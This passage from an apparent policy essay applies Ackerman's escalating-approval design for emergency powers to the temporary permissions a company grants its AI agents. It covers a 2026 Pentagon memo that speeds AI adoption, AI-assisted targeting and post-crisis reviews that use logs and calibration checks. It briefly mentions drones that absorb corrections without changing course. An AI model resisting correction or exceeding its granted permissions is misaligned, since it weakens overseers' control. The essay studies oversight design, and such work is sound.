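Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, proposed a way to make each renewal harder than the last. He designed it for democracies that face occasional terrorist attacks. The government could act alone for a week, or two if the legislature was not in session. After that, a growing share of legislators would have to agree. The company could use a similar ladder for the extra freedoms it gives its agents:

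| Ackerman's period | Votes needed | Company's period | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | First 4 hours | Security manager on duty |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | Up to 24 hours | Also a senior engineer outside the response team |
| Next two months | 60% | Up to 3 days | Also the head of a department that the rules affect |
| Next two months | 70% | Up to a week | Also the chief executive |
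| Every two months after that | 80% | Each further week | Also an outside auditor |

Ackerman argued that regular votes force a public debate about whether the emergency is still necessary. If each extension requires a larger majority than the last, a smaller minority can block it, so a government that expects to need the opposition's votes has a reason to use its powers mildly. The rising threshold also helps legislators who want to end the emergency, because someone who has already voted for it twice can oppose a third extension without looking weak on terrorism.

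South Africa has a simpler version. A simple majority can approve an emergency for 21 days and extend it once for up to three months, and every later extension needs 60 percent. When Ackerman wrote, one party held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 percent, and could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own. The company's ladder would have a similar weakness if it only added more senior managers. A chief executive who likes the savings from fewer reviewers is not an independent check, so the ladder also includes an auditor and a department head who bears the consequences.

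The people who approve a renewal also need independent information. Ackerman would give opposition members most of the seats on the committees that oversee an emergency, with immediate access to all documents. At the company, every approver should be able to read the logs, because the security manager's summary may leave out mistakes.

A government could try to avoid the higher majorities by letting an emergency lapse and declaring a new one. Under Ackerman's plan, the majority needed for a new declaration would start at the level the old emergency had reached and fall one step every two months. The company cannot wait for an auditor if a new attack starts the next morning, so it could let the manager act alone for another four hours but require the higher approval after that.

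A determined minority could end the state of emergency while the threat is still real. Ackerman accepted this risk because he expected 80 percent of legislators to agree to an extension if devastating attacks continued. He thought a fixed limit was worse, and criticised Poland's constitution for allowing 90 days and a single extension of 60, whatever the conditions. Officials who still faced a real emergency on day 151 would be tempted to break the law. He also acknowledged the more basic objection that officials who have emergency powers will find reasons to use them. This is a reason for the company to count declarations as well as renewals.

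### "Wartime speed" in the US military

In January 2026 the US military adopted an emergency approach to AI without an end date. A memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, uses the term "wartime footing" and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". It says they should be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of release. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials must eliminate obstacles in areas including testing, certification and security authorisation.

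Hegseth gave his reasons in a speech that month, which the Department of War published as *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He argued that committees met without deciding anything, that weapons arrived years late, and that rivals were already in an arms race. He considered moving too slowly more dangerous than imperfectly aligned AI.

Part of this case is strong. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) agree in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that removing barriers was overdue. A security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, while the models change every few months. The military also used Claude in the 2026 campaign against Iran, to help generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

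Kane and Chaudhry object that the Pentagon cannot adequately test what it adopts. Hegseth cut the staff of its operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes. In 2024 tests, the Maven targeting system identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. No public figures show whether it has improved. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up security authorisation but keep a separate test of whether each model works.

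Jessica Tillipman, a law professor, makes the narrower criticism that the memo lets the board waive requirements but mentions no safeguards to replace them (Kirkland 2026, *Professor*). For example, a commander who skips a test could have analysts spend the first month checking every target the model suggests.

The policy has no exit condition, and Hegseth expects the race to last for the foreseeable future. The policy began before the 38-day Iran campaign, and a presidential memorandum in June, after the campaign, reinforced the push for speed. This is a new set of routine rules defended with wartime arguments. Some of them may be good routine rules, but the Pentagon should justify those for peacetime. Waivers could expire every six months unless someone outside the office that wants the system approves a renewal.

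Undoing the policy later will be difficult. ARI warns that programmes gain supporters and that forces come to depend on the systems they have. Outsiders also have less information about who is responsible. The memo promised a single accountable leader for each priority project, but the Pentagon would not confirm who runs Maven (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The website of the Pentagon's AI office, recently renamed the Super Intelligence Office, now lists only two leaders.

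### The review after a crisis

Sahoo requires a review whenever the control score falls below 0.6. Investigators reconstruct events from the agents' logs, look for the root cause, decide who was accountable and update the rules. In the drone example, they trace the problem to the false sensor data and confirm that the software correctly identified which beliefs depended on it. They also recommend stricter tests for drones that tend to absorb corrections without changing course. Technical details would stay classified, but civilian overseers would learn that the incident happened, who was accountable and what changed.

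The trigger is too narrow for the company, because an attack could do serious damage while the agents obey every order and the score stays at 0.9. The company should review every declared crisis, including false alarms, and every fall in the score below 0.6. Ackerman wanted an opposition member to lead the inquiry into an emergency and publish a report within a year. The company could likewise appoint someone who took no part in the response to lead the review and report within a month.

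A review can use only what the company recorded at the time. The logs should include:

- each change of operating state, the readings behind it and who approved it
- each temporary permission, with the times when someone granted, used and withdrew it
- each agent's actions and the information it had when it took them
- each request, how long it waited, the answer and what the reviewer's screen showed

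Investigators should check the agents' logs against firewall and server records.

Nobody can reconstruct thousands of decisions in detail, so reviewers should examine every irreversible action, override, and renewal, and every request that nobody answered in time. A random sample of the remaining actions would show whether the agents made many small mistakes. The review should also cover decisions to do nothing, as OpenAI's decision to let its evaluation continue in June 2026 shows.

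People who know how a crisis ended tend to judge decisions by their results. Suppose an agent disconnected a branch office when the evidence gave an 80 percent chance that an intruder was inside, and the intruder turned out not to be there. If a needless disconnection is a loss of 50 and a late response is a loss of 20, the expected loss was 10 from acting (0.2 × 50) and 16 from waiting (0.8 × 20). The agent made the right choice and was unlucky. At 50 percent, the expected loss would have been 25 from acting and 10 from waiting, so disconnecting the office would have been a mistake even if the intruder had been there.

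This method excuses too much if the agent's estimates were poor. Investigators should therefore group similar decisions and check whether an intruder was present in about 80 percent of the cases where the agent estimated an 80 percent chance of one. They should also check whether the agent ignored evidence available at the time.

Some crisis measures belong in the routine rules, such as better logs or a faster way to reach the security manager. The agents should lose their permission to disconnect laptops without approval, even if it worked perfectly during the attack. On ordinary days reviewers are rarely late and make fewer mistakes than the agents, so the decision should return to them. The company should let each extra permission lapse and work under the old rules for a month before anyone may propose making it permanent, so that the proposal has to rest on evidence from ordinary days.
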